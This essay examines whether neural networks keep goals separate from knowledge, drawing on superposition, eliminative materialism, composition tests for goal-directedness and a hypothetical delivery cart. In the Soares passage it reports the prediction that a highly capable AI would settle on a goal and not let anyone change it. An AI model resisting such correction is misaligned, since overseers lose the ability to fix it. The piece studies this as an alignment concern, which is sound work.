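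The same high standard applies in the debate about beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* describes the view that some or all ordinary mental states have "no home, at any level of analysis", in an accurate account of the mind. It distinguishes this from the view that a category is real but unsuited to science. Botanists have no use for the category "weed", because it depends on what gardeners dislike, yet gardens still contain weeds. Similarly, a science of individual neurons might have no use for "goal" even if the network has goals.

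At the level of behaviour, Abel and Ho suggest a positive criterion, which is that goals combine with new knowledge to guide action. They call this "perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behavior". For example, a marathon runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps will add stretching to her routine. Psychologists use the same idea to tell goals from habits in rats. They move the water in a maze to a new place, and if a rat with little training stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence that the rat was pursuing a goal.

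Learned behaviours don't combine in this way. In another of Abel and Ho's examples, a rat in one situation wants a big piece of cheese and a small blue one, and in another it wants the big piece and a small pink one. Averaging the two routes may send the rat straight to the big piece, past both small ones. If the rat instead combines the goals and then plans a route, it can collect all three pieces.

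We can test the cart by telling it about a new ramp, once while it is heading for the kitchen and once while it is heading for the dock. If it finds the right route each time, and these combinations of goal and information never occurred in training, then at least one useful description of the cart separates its goal from its knowledge. A network with thoroughly mixed neurons can pass this test. The agent with only action values fails it when the glass door appears, even if it keeps each value in its own neuron.

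Abel and Ho do not offer composition as a necessary and sufficient condition for having a goal, and the test can mislead in both directions. A cart that has the goal might still ignore the ramp because it plans badly, or because the new information never reached the part of the network that steers. A language model may pass easily when someone states the goal in a prompt, but that is little evidence about dispositions that are the same in every conversation.

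But if a system failed every such test and researchers found no division inside it either, neither "it knows what people value but doesn't care" nor "it knows and cares" would describe it.

For instance, a cart with merged action values might park in front of a fire exit because parking there scored well in training. The cart would block the exit even though nobody could say whether it was ignorant of the exit's purpose or indifferent to it. Because the system would behave the same way, we would need to reword the worry but not find a new solution. The new wording might be that a system's actions can harm people even when its answers about human values are accurate.

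Some of the remaining dispute may be about wording. Stich came to suspect that the claim "there are no beliefs" is neither true nor false. If the common-sense theory of beliefs is badly wrong, we could say that beliefs don't exist or that they exist but differ from what we thought, and he doubted that anything determines which is correct. Similarly, there could be no fact about whether a sufficiently tangled network has goals. But how we describe the network doesn't change how dangerous it is.

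Soares, who defends the knowing–caring distinction, has said that his worry about aiming an AI doesn't assume that its goal is stored in a separate part. He expects the first artificial minds to be a mess with no clearly separate goal, and he thinks that directing powerful cognition at anything at all is a large part of the problem. He also expects that a vastly more capable system would eventually resolve this mess and pursue a particular goal, at least in its behaviour, and that by then it would not let anyone change that goal.

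Soares was clarifying his position, not arguing for it, so his statement doesn't show that the worry is justified. But it makes clear that evidence against a clean goal slot doesn't refute his version of the worry. His prediction about more capable systems can be challenged, but mixed neurons in present networks aren't grounds for doing so.

### The sign of the link

Superposition does not support the most reassuring conclusion, that a system which knows what people value therefore cares about it. Superposition makes knowledge affect motivation through interference, but that interference has no tendency to change motivation in a helpful way.

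Suppose the cart represents, at strength 3, that someone wants to get past, and that it also has a feature for the motivation to give way. If the two directions have the typical overlap of 1/64, the knowledge shifts the reading of the motivation by about 0.05. The overlap is as likely to be negative as positive, so in about half of all such networks, noticing the person would make the cart very slightly less inclined to give way. If the cart represented 20 unrelated things that people value, the chance that all 20 overlaps were positive would be about one in a million.

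Larger overlaps would make the effect stronger but would not correct its sign. A con artist's actions depend very closely on what the victim wants, and a torturer may need an accurate idea of what hurts. In both, knowledge of what other people value strongly and dependably influences action, but that influence does not serve those values.

Interference also lacks the flexibility that caring requires. If the person in the corridor wants the cart to stop and hand over a parcel, giving way is the wrong response, and a cart that cared would use this information to choose a different action. Interference from "someone wants to get past" pushes the cart's motivation by a fixed amount for a given strength, whatever else the cart has learned about the person. Caring about people is therefore a demanding case of composition, because new information about what someone wants has to change the action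 to serve that want.

Training can create such a link, or its opposite. Training on documents about well-behaved AIs made models choose misaligned actions less often, while training on wrong answers to math questions made another model's answers to unrelated questions worse. In both cases, the content of the training data explains the direction of the change much better than shared neurons do.

A defender could instead make the link true by definition, by holding that nobody really knows a value without being moved by it. On this view, ChatGPT in Yudkowsky and Soares's example doesn't know that people with psychosis should take their medication, although it gives the right answer when asked. The worry then applies to systems that describe and predict human values accurately without knowing them in this sense.

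One also can't combine this reassuring conclusion with the claim that there is no fact about what the system believes as opposed to what it wants. Someone who makes that claim can't start from the premise that the system *knows* what people value and infer that it has a further attitude of caring.

### Small effects that add up

Defenders of the argument from mixed neurons have a better reply. They can concede that any one goal and any one fact are nearly separate, but argue that the small effects add up. A standing goal interferes with every reading, the offsets in later layers come to depend on its presence, and the facts relevant to it may overlap with it far more than they would by chance.

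Small errors also accumulate over long tasks. If changing the goal gives the cart a 0.1% chance of misreading a fact at each step, independently of the other steps, the cart will make at least one mistake on about 63% of journeys of 1,000 steps. A goal and a body of knowledge could therefore depend on each other in practice even if every pair of features looks almost independent when tested on its own.

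Carlsmith's example of Bob, whose compassion would make him worse at factory farming, suggests how a dependence of this kind could even favor good motivation. Suppose a model could predict people's distress only by activating something that also discouraged it from causing distress. Removing the discouragement would then make the model worse at predicting distress, so a model with this knowledge would also have some of the motivation. The geometry of superposition allows this but doesn't make it likely.

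Experiments could support this empirical claim. Researchers could change a standing goal in a capable model, then test its knowledge of a large sample of facts, including many that occurred together with the goal in training. They would need to test this knowledge both in single questions and over long tasks, and compare the damage with the damage from a random change of the same size. If changing the goal did more damage, and did similar damage in independently trained models, that would be evidence of functional dependence.

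Such a test would still have to distinguish a deep dependence on the old goal from offsets that are out of date. If a little more training under the new goal restored the model's answers without restoring the old goal, the knowledge had been calibrated to the old goal but did not require it. The experiments on harmfulness and refusal found substantial separation, but they tested only one kind of judgement and one kind of response in small models, so they can't rule out a dependence spread over thousands of facts.
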